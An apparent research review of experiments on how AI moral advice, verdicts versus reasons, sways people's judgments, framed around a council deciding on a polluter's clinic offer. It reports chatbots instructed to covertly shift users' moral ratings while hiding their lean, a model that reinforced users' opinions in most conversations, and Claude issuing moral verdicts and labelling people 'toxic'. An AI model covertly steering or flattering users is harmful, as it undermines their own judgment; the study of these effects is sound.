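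The no-reasons version may have contained a reason, too. The retelling repeated that the uncle would pay $200 and an online buyer $300, and that difference is the main reason to break the promise. A reader who sees "sell it for more" followed by the two prices can work out the argument herself. She may have changed her mind because she thought about the money, in which case she wasn't deferring in Howell's sense. To find out, the researchers would have had to withdraw the recommendation later and see whether her view changed back. In the clinic case, too, a councillor who reads only "accept the money" already knows about the hour's journey.

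The researchers hadn't predicted the reaction to absurd reasons when they registered the study, and they advise caution about it. If the result holds up, people read the reasons at least well enough to notice nonsense. This offers little protection against selective reasons, though, because nothing alerts readers to an omission.

### An experiment in which reasons mattered

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, by Yana Venerina and colleagues at a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, reports the opposite result. They adapted the method psychologist Solomon Asch used in the 1950s to test whether people would go along with a group that unanimously gave wrong answers. Their 165 participants judged 18 trolley-style dilemmas, such as whether to break a window to rescue five children when doing so would knock someone off the sill to his death.

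The study had four groups of about 41 people. One group answered without hearing anyone else. In another, each participant joined a video call with six actors who posed as participants and all gave the same scripted answers. For the other two groups, an assistant played recordings in a robotic voice, which participants took to be an autonomous AI. One of these groups heard only the AI's answer to each dilemma, and the other also heard one or two sentences of justification, for example that an option would save more lives. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what most Russian respondents consider right.

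People conformed more to the AI when it justified its answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, where a lower score means more conformity, the average was 1.56 for bare answers and 1.23 for justified ones. The difference is 0.80 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large, although it is only a third of a point on the scale. People conformed about as much to the AI with justifications as to the six actors, whose group scored 1.12.

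Participants also wrote down each answer privately after giving it aloud. In the group with the actors, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, which means many people were only pretending to agree. With the AI that justified its answers, the figure was 2.6 percent, so people who agreed with it seem to have meant it, at least at the time.

In interviews afterwards, several people who had heard the bare answers attributed them to the AI being soulless or not fully trained, whereas people who had heard justifications tended to credit the AI with knowing about ethics. One of them seems to have responded to the AI's reason, because they had thought an action was categorically wrong but found the case less clear after the AI pointed out that everyone involved had been in the same position.

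The study's main weakness is its measure of conformity. Venerina and colleagues first define conformity as the share of the 12 critical dilemmas on which a participant agreed with the scripted answer. But their analysis uses the average distance between a participant's ratings and "predicted" ratings, which they say came from the group that heard no advice. Taken literally, a low score would mean that a participant answered like someone who had heard no advice, which is the opposite of conforming. The conclusion follows only if the predicted ratings were the scripted ones. That is probably what they meant, since the group with the actors also scored low, but the 0.80 is hard to rely on until someone clears this up. The experiment also can't give a steering figure, because everyone who heard the AI heard it favor the same answers.

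The study does provide a small test of the escape account, because the researchers measured people's mood before and after. Negative feelings rose in all four groups, and they rose no less in the three groups that heard an answer than in the one that didn't. The study therefore found no sign that advice relieves people of a burden. But the groups were small, and an answer that seems wrong to someone may not bring relief.

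### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison can settle which difference mattered.

| | Footbridge | Everyday dilemmas (third study) | Russian experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test dilemmas per person | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Recommended answer | For or against the sacrifice | Always the selfish option | Against the common view on 12 of 18 |
| Delivery | Written transcript | Written, after a live chat | Robotic voice |
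| Bare and reasoned versions equally long | No | Yes | No |
| People judged before the advice | No | Yes | No |
| Adding reasons had a detectable effect | No | No | Yes |

Length alone is a poor explanation, because the reasoned advice was also longer in the footbridge experiment and had no advantage there. Length could still explain part of the Russian result. A robotic voice that gives an answer and stops may sound faulty, so any extra sentence might have helped.

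Asking people to judge first doesn't explain the pattern either, because neither the footbridge experiment nor the Russian one asked them to. It might partly explain why the shifts in the everyday dilemmas were modest, since people may want to stand by an answer they have just given. But in another of Wolff's studies, people decided before receiving advice, and many of those whose advisers disagreed with them still changed their decisions.

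The unusual answers in the Russian experiment are a more promising explanation, and they fit the idea of red flags. An answer that contradicts common morality looks like a mistake when it comes without reasons. One participant who heard such an answer wondered whether they had misunderstood the question, read it again, and kept their own view. A sentence about saving more lives could make the same answer look thought through. If so, reasons can make people more willing to accept a verdict that seems wrong, but add little when the verdict already seems acceptable.

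The footbridge results don't fit this explanation well. Most people think it is wrong to push the stranger, yet over three-quarters of participants approved of it after reading one bare sentence in favour. A single strange answer evidently wasn't enough to make them reject the advice. Twelve strange answers out of eighteen might be, because by then people have good evidence that something is wrong with the adviser. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, a record of useless advice did not reduce AdviceAI's influence, but the final piece of advice always came with sensible reasons, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict that idea. None of these experiments gave people a bare verdict from an adviser that had just given nonsensical advice, and reasons may matter most in that situation.

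People may also respond differently to spoken advice than to written advice. A reader can find the recommendation and skip the rest, but someone who has to answer after a recording finishes will normally hear the justification too. Researchers could test this by presenting the same advice in both forms.

Results vary a lot even when the dilemma stays the same. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, gave Japanese participants reasoned advice from GPT-4 on both versions of the trolley problem. The advice changed their judgments about switching the trolley to another track but had no detectable effect on the footbridge version. In a separate group that received no advice, 50 percent approved of the sacrifice in the switch version and 23 percent in the footbridge version. Yet in the 2023 experiment by Krügel and colleagues, reasoned advice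 on the footbridge dilemma steered American participants by 43 points or more. Some of the gap may arise because that experiment dropped people who had misremembered the advice, a step that Ikeda doesn't describe. The direction of the advice can also matter. In Wolff's first study, which used nine life-and-death dilemmas, advice against sacrificing someone changed people's decisions, but advice in favour mostly didn't.

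On balance, the two experiments in which reasons made no detectable difference deserve more weight. They were much larger, their measures are clear, and two teams working independently reached the same result with very different dilemmas. They support a fairly narrow conclusion: if a verdict already looks acceptable, adding reasons makes people little or no more likely to adopt it. The participants had no personal connection to the cases and nothing at stake. In the footbridge experiment, they earned $1.25 for about five minutes. A council that must defend its vote at a public meeting has more cause to read the reasons behind a verdict.

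### Reasons without a verdict

These results lend some support to the worry that verdicts displace thinking. But the experiments can't show how much reasons alone would influence people, because everyone who received advice in them received a verdict.

For example, suppose that a bare verdict steers 59 people out of 100, and that reasons alone would steer 40, all of them among the 59. Adding the reasons to the verdict would then change nothing, so an experiment that compared the verdict with and without reasons would find no difference. It would also find no difference if reasons alone steered nobody. The footbridge figures therefore fit both the first position, that leaving out the verdict greatly reduces steering, and the third, that most of the influence remains without it.

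The experiments don't show whether the reasons helped anyone understand, either. None of the three teams asked participants to explain their judgment to someone else or apply it to a new case, so such a benefit would not have appeared in the results.

None of the three experiments tested reasons without a verdict, but this condition would be easy to add to the footbridge study. Krügel and colleagues made their bare verdicts by deleting the argument from each transcript and keeping the sentence of advice. Two new groups could each read one of the same transcripts with the advice deleted and the argument kept. The difference between these groups would show how much reasons alone steer people, and the researchers could compare it with the 54 and 59 points from verdicts alone. Since an argument for one side makes the adviser's view fairly obvious, two more groups should read considerations on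 both sides, selected and weighted by an adviser who favours the sacrifice in one version and opposes it in the other.

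## Whether leaving out the verdict reduces an adviser's influence

No published study appears to have taken a piece of moral advice, such as the advice in the footbridge experiment, removed the verdict but kept the argument, and measured how much less it influenced people. Two experiments from 2026 come fairly close. In both, people's views shifted after they talked with a chatbot that had no instructions to take a side.

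### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay in the city their partner likes. Each participant worked through three dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each one.

The study introduced AI only at the second dilemma. Before writing their advice, 150 participants chatted for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action, argue for any value or settle the dilemma. The other 50 participants read a fixed, AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

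The questionnaire measured how much weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and care for others. People who chatted shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal values than people who read the text, on a scale built from ratings of 1 to 6. That is 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. All three models moved people in the same direction. The difference had disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

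So people's priorities can shift even when they talk to a model instructed not to recommend anything. It's less clear whether the models steered them, because nobody talked to a model with the opposite lean. Rahman and colleagues connect the shift with the individualistic Western values that other researchers have found in chatbots. But talking to anybody for ten minutes about a better job might make people think more about ambition. Participants borrowed words and ideas from their own chats, but the borrowing didn't explain whose priorities shifted. The researchers didn't score which option people recommended, so it's unclear whether the shift affected anyone's advice.

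The reading group is also relevant because a fixed list of considerations resembles the reasons-only reply about the clinic more than a chat does. The group's average values moved only about a third as far as the chat groups' did, and in a different direction. A written list may therefore influence people less than a conversation, in which a model can dwell on some considerations and drop others. But the researchers made sure that the text added nothing to the dilemma, and an adviser's list would usually add something.

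The influence was also brief. Rahman and colleagues contrast it with an experiment by Teng and colleagues, in which five-minute chats with a bot that was trying to change people's moral judgments had effects two weeks later. The two experiments measured different things, so the contrast is only suggestive. Even brief influence can be enough if the council consults the system just before it votes.

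### A chatbot without an assigned opinion

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) is more informative about steering because it had the model lean opposite ways with different groups. The 616 British participants rated whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Most of them then talked aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes and answered again. The researchers told the model to hold one view with some participants and the opposite view with others, and gave it no view with a third group. A fourth group only recorded their own opinions. The table shows how far opinions moved compared with that group.

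| Instruction to the model | Change in opinion | Conversations in which it brought in new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hold that feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 | 98% |
| Hold that feminism has gone too far | +0.38 | 88% |
| No view | −0.37 | 73% |

The two assigned views produced steering of 1.34 points. With no assigned view, the model moved people towards "not far enough" about 40 percent as far as when it was told to hold that opinion. The 0.37 estimate has a margin of error of about 0.27, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

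This is probably the best available estimate of how much influence remains when an adviser has no assigned position. It doesn't quite measure influence without a verdict, because the model wasn't told to withhold its opinion and may have given it in some conversations. A model that never did so might have influenced people less. The topic is also political, and people may hold firmer opinions about feminism than about a stranger's laptop.

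Participants in all three groups found the model about equally persuasive, although it influenced some groups much more than others. This fits the worry that people can't easily tell how much an adviser influences them.

A smaller experiment suggests that a balanced chatbot influences people less than one that openly disagrees with them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59 percent of participants changed their opinion after talking with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31 percent after talking with a balanced one. Only 83 people took part, though, and some of the 31 percent might have changed their minds anyway. The figures also count changes in any direction, so they don't measure whether the chatbots moved people toward a particular view.

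A chatbot that gives only accurate facts can also influence people by how it frames them. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same accurate facts, but one framed them to favour lower spending, one to favour higher spending, and one neutrally. Compared with people who talked to the neutral chatbot, those who talked to the other two shifted their preferences in the direction of the framing. Some people reacted against it, including more than half of the liberals who heard the case for higher spending.

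### Evidence for and against, with no recommendation

Outside ethics, researchers have been testing advice without recommendations for several years. Much of this work draws on "evaluative AI", which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023. Miller objected to systems that give an answer and then defend it. Some users accept wrong answers and others reject correct ones, and the explanation often helps neither group much.

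Miller's example, which Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues describe in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), is a system that helps a doctor diagnose a suspicious patch of skin:

1. The system sets aside the unlikely diagnoses and shows several plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma.
2. The doctor chooses which of them to look into, and in what order.
3. The system gives the evidence for and against each one.
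4. The doctor combines this with her own knowledge and decides.

For the clinic, the system might offer three options: accepting, refusing, and accepting without the firm's name on the building. It would then give the considerations for and against whichever option the council picked. Because the council chooses the order, the system has one less way to weight the reasons. But the system still selects the options, so if it leaves out suing the firm as unrealistic, the council never sees the case for it.

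People can also infer the missing recommendation from the evidence. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool for skin images that uses a measure called weight of evidence. This compares how likely a feature is if a diagnosis is right with how likely it is if the diagnosis is wrong. A doctor who could see all the weights could add them up and roughly tell which diagnosis the tool favours.

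Using evaluative AI takes more effort than reading a recommendation, so its supporters suggest it for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to think about, such as the one about the clinic.

### How people do without a recommendation

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested the idea on a task with a known answer. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated how likely each person was to earn more than the median income. One group had no help, a second saw an AI's estimate, a third saw the evidence for and against, and a fourth saw both. The fifth group, which represented evaluative AI, could press buttons to see the evidence on each side. Its estimates were not significantly better. Participants engaged with the evidence only superficially, although accurate estimates could earn them a bonus of up to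 £6.

An earlier experiment by Le and colleagues, which Kornowicz discusses, had found the opposite. Evidence without a recommendation improved people's judgments of house prices and took them no longer. The two tasks differed in several ways, but the difference that seems most relevant to chatbots is that Le and colleagues displayed some evidence from the start, while Kornowicz's evaluative group had to ask for it. People may use evidence they are shown but not bother to request it. If so, a chatbot that raises objections only when the council asks will often not raise them at all.

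In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 medical providers to decide under time pressure whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The providers had no AI help in some cases. In others, they saw a display that organised the patient's information, with or without a recommendation.

The providers were more likely to decide correctly with both information and a recommendation from the AI than with no help, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. Information alone didn't significantly improve their decisions. However, the two kinds of AI help didn't differ significantly from each other, and 35 people are too few to establish whether the recommendation made the difference. Neither kind slowed the providers down. The version with recommendations was the most popular, although some providers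 thought that recommendations lacked nuance or could bias them.

Recommendations may limit how much people learn, which a test of accuracy would not measure. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people made decisions about nutrition. Those who got an AI's explanations without its recommendations learned more about nutrition than people who had no AI. People who saw a recommendation after making their own decision showed no such gain. This is some of the best evidence for the first position, because it suggests that leaving out the answer can make people engage more with the reasons. However, nobody seems to have tested whether people learn to judge moral cases in the same way.

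Other comparisons found advantages to both approaches. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. In the first, by Ma and colleagues, an AI helped people classify texts by recommending an answer, setting out the points for and against each answer, or arguing against the answer the person preferred. Each method had strengths and weaknesses, and recommending wasn't always the most effective. In the second, pilots relied less on wrong advice when the AI gave them information throughout the decision than when it gave recommendations, and they accepted the information more readily. Combining information and recommendations led to the fastest decisions.

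In an experiment by Reicherts and colleagues, 21 people managed an imaginary investment portfolio. One AI recommended investments, while the other commented on the reasoning participants had written down. The comments led to slightly better portfolios, but the recommendations gave people more new ideas for less effort. Participants split evenly over which AI they preferred.

People sometimes look at the evidence even when they are given a verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI fact-checker. The AI always displayed its verdict on a claim, so the study can't show what happens without one. Participants could open two documents on the same screen, and they overwhelmingly named this evidence as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. In early trials, some people focused so much on the documents that they ignored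 the AI, so the researchers changed the task to make them consider its verdict.

But seeing the evidence took only one click. Warren and colleagues cite another study in which chatbot answers linked to outside sources, and people opened at least one only 22 to 28 percent of the time. The council might likewise read a short list of reasons under a verdict but never open the firm's pollution record.

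### Questions without an agreed answer

Researchers could score most of these tasks because they knew the right answers. Nobody has such answers for the clinic, so a study of moral advice can't count how often people follow wrong advice.

It can still measure steering, which is closely related but doesn't depend on knowing which option is right. If pilots follow wrong advice less often when they get information instead of a recommendation, without following right advice more often, the information steers them less than the recommendation does. That result could plausibly apply to moral questions, although pilots are experts and most people who ask a chatbot for moral advice are not.

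Findings about accuracy apply less well to moral advice. If the recommendations in the medical study helped at all, that was because most of them were right, and the evidence doesn't show that most AI moral verdicts are. The reasons also differ, because the AI in the income task learned from data on thousands of people how much each fact should count, whereas no such data can show how much the council should care about the firm's reputation. People who get only moral considerations are therefore freer to weigh them in their own way, but an adviser's hints about weight may also influence them more.

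The findings about effort are more likely to apply. If people barely look at evidence that could earn them money, many probably won't work carefully through a list of moral considerations either.

### Counsellors and decision aids

Genetic counsellors help people decide, for example, whether to have a test for an inherited disease or continue a pregnancy. For decades, their profession has aimed to be "non-directive", meaning that counsellors try to advise without recommending a choice. *Nondirectiveness in Genetic Counseling* (Michie and colleagues, 1997) examined transcripts of 131 consultations. On average, each contained almost six statements of advice and about as many evaluative remarks.

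Even trained professionals who aim to be non-directive often give advice, and a chatbot instructed not to recommend anything may still do so. To find out whether it complies, someone has to read what it writes, including remarks that evaluate an option without quite recommending it.

Patient decision aids are a more encouraging precedent. These are leaflets, videos and websites that set out the benefits and harms of each treatment, help patients consider what matters to them, and don't recommend a choice. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey et al., 2024) reviewed 209 trials. People who used the aids knew more about their options than people who received usual care, and more often made choices that matched their values.

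This is much more evidence than exists for any AI adviser. It shows that advice without a verdict can help people, but not that leaving out the verdict causes the benefit. Patients in usual care often get less information too, so the aids might work just as well with a recommendation at the end. Decision aids are also easier to check for balance than a chatbot's advice, because a team can write one leaflet, have patients and doctors review it, and give everyone the same text. A chatbot writes a new list each time, and usually nobody checks it.

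### Whether users accept advice without a verdict

A counsellor or a chatbot may start with a balanced list, but the person can keep asking for a verdict. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might distort people's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values.

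In some of these conversations, users asked Claude for moral verdicts or for permission, and often accepted the answer. Some wrote messages like "tell me what to do" and "you know better than me". Claude described people in users' lives as "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about those relationships, without asking them to work out what they valued. Other users sent messages that Claude had written for them, and some later regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own.

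The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, although rates were higher when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. Some people in these conversations pressed for a verdict. But the researchers picked out the conversations because they looked risky, so the conversations don't show how a typical person responds to moral advice.

Companies also have a reason to provide verdicts. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risks got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores replies during training and was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. It sometimes gave the riskier reply the higher score. A chatbot trained to give only reasons might therefore go back to giving verdicts if the company later trained it to please users.

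Even without such training, ordinary questions can elicit the verdict. Suppose the council has received the reasons-only reply about the clinic, and a councillor asks, "What would you do?" Any direct answer is a verdict. If the system refuses to give one, she can ask whether the hour's journey matters more than the firm's reputation, then whether it matters more than the council's independence. From a few such answers she can work out which option the system favours.

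She may also get a verdict without wanting one. If she asks for a one-sentence summary, the system must leave out some considerations and choose which to put after the "but", so the summary may sound like advice. If she asks for a draft of the motion for Thursday's meeting, the system must write either "accept" or "refuse", unless it drafts both versions.

She may instead supply the verdict herself by asking, "So we should accept?" Frantzi and colleagues judged that the model had reinforced the user's opinion without really challenging it in 98 percent of the conversations in which it had no assigned view. If the system would also have agreed with "So we should refuse?", it hasn't steered her, but its agreement doesn't independently confirm her verdict.

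## Whether the choice of reasons changes minds, and what models leave out

A chatbot with no assigned view may not slant its reasons much, so studying one can't show how far slanted reasons could shift people's views. Researchers have to create the slant themselves to measure that. Three experiments from 2026 did this with moral questions, but only one told the chatbot to hide which side it favored.

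### Chatbots that argue in a chosen direction

That experiment comes closest to testing the selection of reasons by itself. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. Participants then talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to lower the rating if it was initially above 5 and raise it if it was below 5.

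The chatbot was instructed to raise a rating by stressing considerations such as foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role, and to lower one by stressing the pressures on the person and the chance of putting things right. It was told to make these points through questions and comparisons, without saying which way it was pushing. These instructions ruled out giving a verdict, but Teng and colleagues report no check that the chatbot always complied.

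Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Each participant also rated four acts before and after chatting about something neutral, such as cats and dogs, and those ratings hardly changed. Two weeks later, the averages for the discussed acts had moved a little further, to 4.7 and 6.8. The researchers describe the effect as strengthening, but neither later change was statistically significant.

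The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people give them a second time. High ratings of acts that people hadn't discussed were steady on the day but had fallen significantly two weeks later, so drift can't explain the immediate shift but could explain part of the shift that remained after two weeks.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of slanted reasons from the effect of thinking about a case for five minutes. Someone who has called an act very wrong may judge it less harshly after discussing it with anybody. A third chatbot that discussed the acts even-handedly would have shown how much the slant added.

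Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers infer from this that participants didn't notice the influence. But the researchers didn't ask them whether the chatbot favoured a side, and people can like an adviser even when they notice that it does.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, ran a cleaner comparison by randomly assigning each person to a version of GPT-4o with either a utilitarian or a deontological outlook. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with their assigned chatbot and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more. Doing harm leads to a better overall result in half of the dilemmas but not in the rest. People who accept harm only when it leads to a better result score high on utilitarian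 inclination, while people who reject it in both kinds of dilemma score high on deontological inclination.

Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, both in the direction of the model each group had talked to. Two weeks later the gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73, so more than half of the influence remained. Since people judged the same dilemmas each time, some may just have repeated answers they remembered.

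A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the influence carried over to questions the models hadn't discussed. Participants said how likely they would be to vote for 11 new policies, including compulsory vaccination, abortion rights and the death penalty. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological model made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 by strengthening their deontological inclination. The utilitarian model had no comparable effect. The estimate is weaker evidence than the main result because it relies partly on a correlation between people's inclinations and their policy views.

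The analysis doesn't separate replies that told people what to do from replies that only argued. A model built to apply one principle to a dilemma will often give a verdict, so the experiments show more about the effect of slanted advice than about the effect of the choice of reasons alone. The researchers also report no measure of whether participants recognised the outlook behind the replies.

In the third experiment, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), 56 younger and 74 older adults in Japan judged the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem. An experimenter then reminded each person of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing a case against it from five perspectives. The text openly asserted the opposite verdict, and participants read it aloud before judging again.

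In the switch version, 32 percent of people reversed their judgment, and in the footbridge version 37 percent did. The study had no control group that reconsidered without a counterargument, so some people might have changed their minds anyway, or because the experimenter seemed to expect it. Older adults reversed more often than younger ones (39 versus 23 percent in the switch version, 41 versus 32 percent in the footbridge version), but the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance. It might also reflect unfamiliarity with chatbots, which only 12 percent of the older group had used before, compared with 84 percent of the younger group. People who found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their judgment, but general trust in AI made no detectable difference.

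So an openly stated lean doesn't stop people from changing their minds. This limits the openness argument for verdicts but doesn't refute it, because the same arguments might have moved people more if the lean had been hidden. Tamura and colleagues could test this by giving another group the five perspectives without the opening verdict.

### Chatbots left to discuss a topic naturally

Most chatbots have no instructions to push users toward a particular view. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used political questions to test whether a model's ordinary leanings still show up in what its users come to think. Their results go against the prediction that they should, which follows if the choice of reasons always steers people.

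The researchers first had 43 models answer the kinds of questions used to place American politicians and voters on a political scale. For gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, they then picked models near the conservative and liberal ends. For each topic, the 1,523 American participants either talked with a model for three minutes about a policy proposal or talked to nobody, and then said whether they supported the proposal. The researchers told some models to argue for one side, others only to stay on topic and behave naturally, and one to present both sides.

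Telling a model to argue for a side moved people's answers 10.6 percentage points further towards that side than letting it talk naturally did. The natural conversations had no detectable effect, with a difference of −0.2 points between talking to a conservative-leaning model and talking to a liberal-leaning one. A rough calculation from the margin of error suggests that the natural models could have steered people by at most about 4 points on a question that divides them evenly. People who talked to the balanced model answered much like people who had talked to nobody.

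This is good evidence that everyday conversation with a chatbot doesn't always steer people meaningfully, though that may be because the natural models passed on very little of their lean. A model that answers "oppose" when a survey forces it to choose may still give both sides when someone asks an open question. The natural conversations ended on the side the researchers expected 50 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when the model had instructions to argue. Aldahoul and colleagues also collected replies from six systems to real political questions people had asked ChatGPT. A panel of AI judges classified between 64 and 81 percent of each system's replies as neutral.

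The same judges classified more replies as liberal than as conservative for every system. If all the models lean the same way in conversation, comparing them with one another would hide their shared influence. They don't seem to have had such an influence here, since people who talked naturally with either kind of model gave much the same answers as people who talked to the balanced model or to nobody.

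These results are harder to reconcile with those of Frantzi and colleagues, whose chatbot did shift opinions when it had no assigned view. But their conversations were longer, and three minutes may be too short for a slant to build up. Their scale was also finer, while a choice between "support" and "oppose" can't record a shift from strong to weak support.

Americans have also heard most of the arguments about gun control before, so leaving one out would hardly change their minds. A council that has never dealt with an offer from a polluter is less familiar with the relevant arguments, so the political results may understate how much the choice of reasons can sway it.

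### Advisers that argue from a person's own values

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether people would rather consult an adviser that shares their values or one that reaches the decision those values favour. The 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers.

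In one dilemma, the person has to choose between going to her friend Maya's birthday party and staying home to prepare a presentation. For a participant who cared more about kindness than achievement, the researchers assumed that her values favoured the party. The three advisers then replied as follows:

- One recommended the party because being there would show Maya that she cares. This adviser matched both the decision and the values.
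- One recommended the party because turning up would make her look competent and help her reputation. It matched the decision only.
- One recommended staying home because caring for Maya also means keeping up the friendship without overextending herself. It matched the values only.

Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that used their own values to argue for the opposite decision, which received 40 percent of the choices. The adviser that matched both their values and their decision received 31 percent, and the one that matched only their decision received 29 percent.

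The preference is weaker than these figures suggest. Two of the three advisers always recommended the same option, so they split the support of participants who wanted that recommendation. Together they received 60 percent of the choices, compared with the 67 percent expected by chance. The two that argued from the participant's own values received 71 percent, also close to chance. No adviser used other values to argue for the opposite decision, so it's unclear whether people liked the dissenting adviser for its reasons or just because it was the only one that disagreed.

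The "opposite" decision was also opposite only to the one that participants' questionnaire answers favoured. The researchers didn't ask participants what they would do themselves, so some may have picked this adviser because it agreed with them.

The study measures whom people would like to consult. Participants didn't judge a dilemma before and after reading advice, so it doesn't test whether advice changes minds. It doesn't test reasons-only advice either, because all three advisers gave verdicts. The preference also disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as screening job candidates, without first seeing what the advisers would say. In 38 percent of cases, participants wouldn't let any of the advisers act on their behalf.

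Still, Park and colleagues show how easily one value can support either option, which makes a slanted list harder to spot. A councillor who cares most about the sick could hear that a clinic would treat them, or that the people the river made ill deserve to decide whose name goes on the clinic. An adviser that knew her values could favour either option without giving her a reason she rejects. If people also prefer advisers that argue like this, they may seek out the advice they are least likely to question.

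### What models notice

An adviser can also leave out a reason because it didn't notice it, and few evaluations of AI systems would reveal this. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one tested whether models could reach moral verdicts. About half asked for justifications, and a third tested, at least indirectly, whether models could pick out or weigh the morally relevant facts.

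Nearly all the tests used short scenarios in which almost every detail mattered. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing "99% of the work" for the model. By their count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what was relevant.

This matters for advice because the person who asks has already chosen which facts to mention. Suppose a councillor describes the clinic and the hour's journey but doesn't mention that the council is responsible for fining the firm. A model working only from her summary will leave the fines off its list. The omission would be hers, but she would probably take the list as a check on her own thinking. A good adviser would ask what dealings the council has with the firm. Only 3 of the 69 papers tested whether models can identify when they need more information.

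The survey also found no paper that checked whether a model's stated reasons were what led to its verdict. For a reasons-only adviser, the corresponding worry is that its list may omit the consideration that determined which reasons it gave.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and Guyot, 2025) scored models separately on five skills: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgment and recognising what information was missing. On the usual short scenarios, models generally did better than people without expertise in ethics. The researchers also tested whether models could find the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and concluded that ordinary tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning because they leave this task out.

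Newer models may miss less, since they have quickly become better at handling long, messy documents. But the difference between the two tasks will probably still matter. When the council pastes in 40 pages of correspondence with the firm, the adviser has to notice the one letter that mentions future fines.

Another test, *MoReBench* (2025), evaluates how models reason about a case as well as what they conclude. It includes everyday dilemmas that people might bring to a chatbot, and experts have written a rubric for each one, listing the values in tension. Researchers can use these rubrics to check whether a reply mentions what the experts thought it should.

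Scores like these don't measure whether omissions steer people. If a model misses two reasons out of ten, the effect depends on whether it tends to miss reasons on the same side. Random omissions will mislead some people towards accepting and others towards refusing, while a model that always leaves out the victims will push everybody in the same direction. To find out which is happening, researchers would have to sort the missed reasons from many cases by the option they support.

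### Whether models weigh values consistently

A model can mention every relevant reason and still give some of them too much emphasis. Researchers usually score the weight a model gives each reason by comparing it with the weight experts give, as Kilov and colleagues did. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes first testing whether a model's judgments have a coherent structure, and only then asking whether they match anyone's values. The first test has the advantage that nobody needs to settle how much weight each reason should get.

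Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, ran a test of this kind. Suppose a model gives the patients' journey more weight than the victims' objection, and the objection more weight than the council's independence. It should then give the journey more weight than independence. If it does the reverse, its choices are circular, and no set of weights could produce them.

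The researchers gave five models pairs of short descriptions in which someone violated a moral principle, such as fairness or loyalty, and asked which violation was worse. The descriptions covered seven principles, and each model made 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders of presentation, for 60 sets in all. The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to each option instead of collecting repeated answers.

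In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. In just 8 sets, the model favoured the higher-ranked principle in every pair with a probability of at least 90 percent. Wasson and colleagues see this as weak and unstable structure, but it is far from random. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and tossing a coin for each pair would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 tries.

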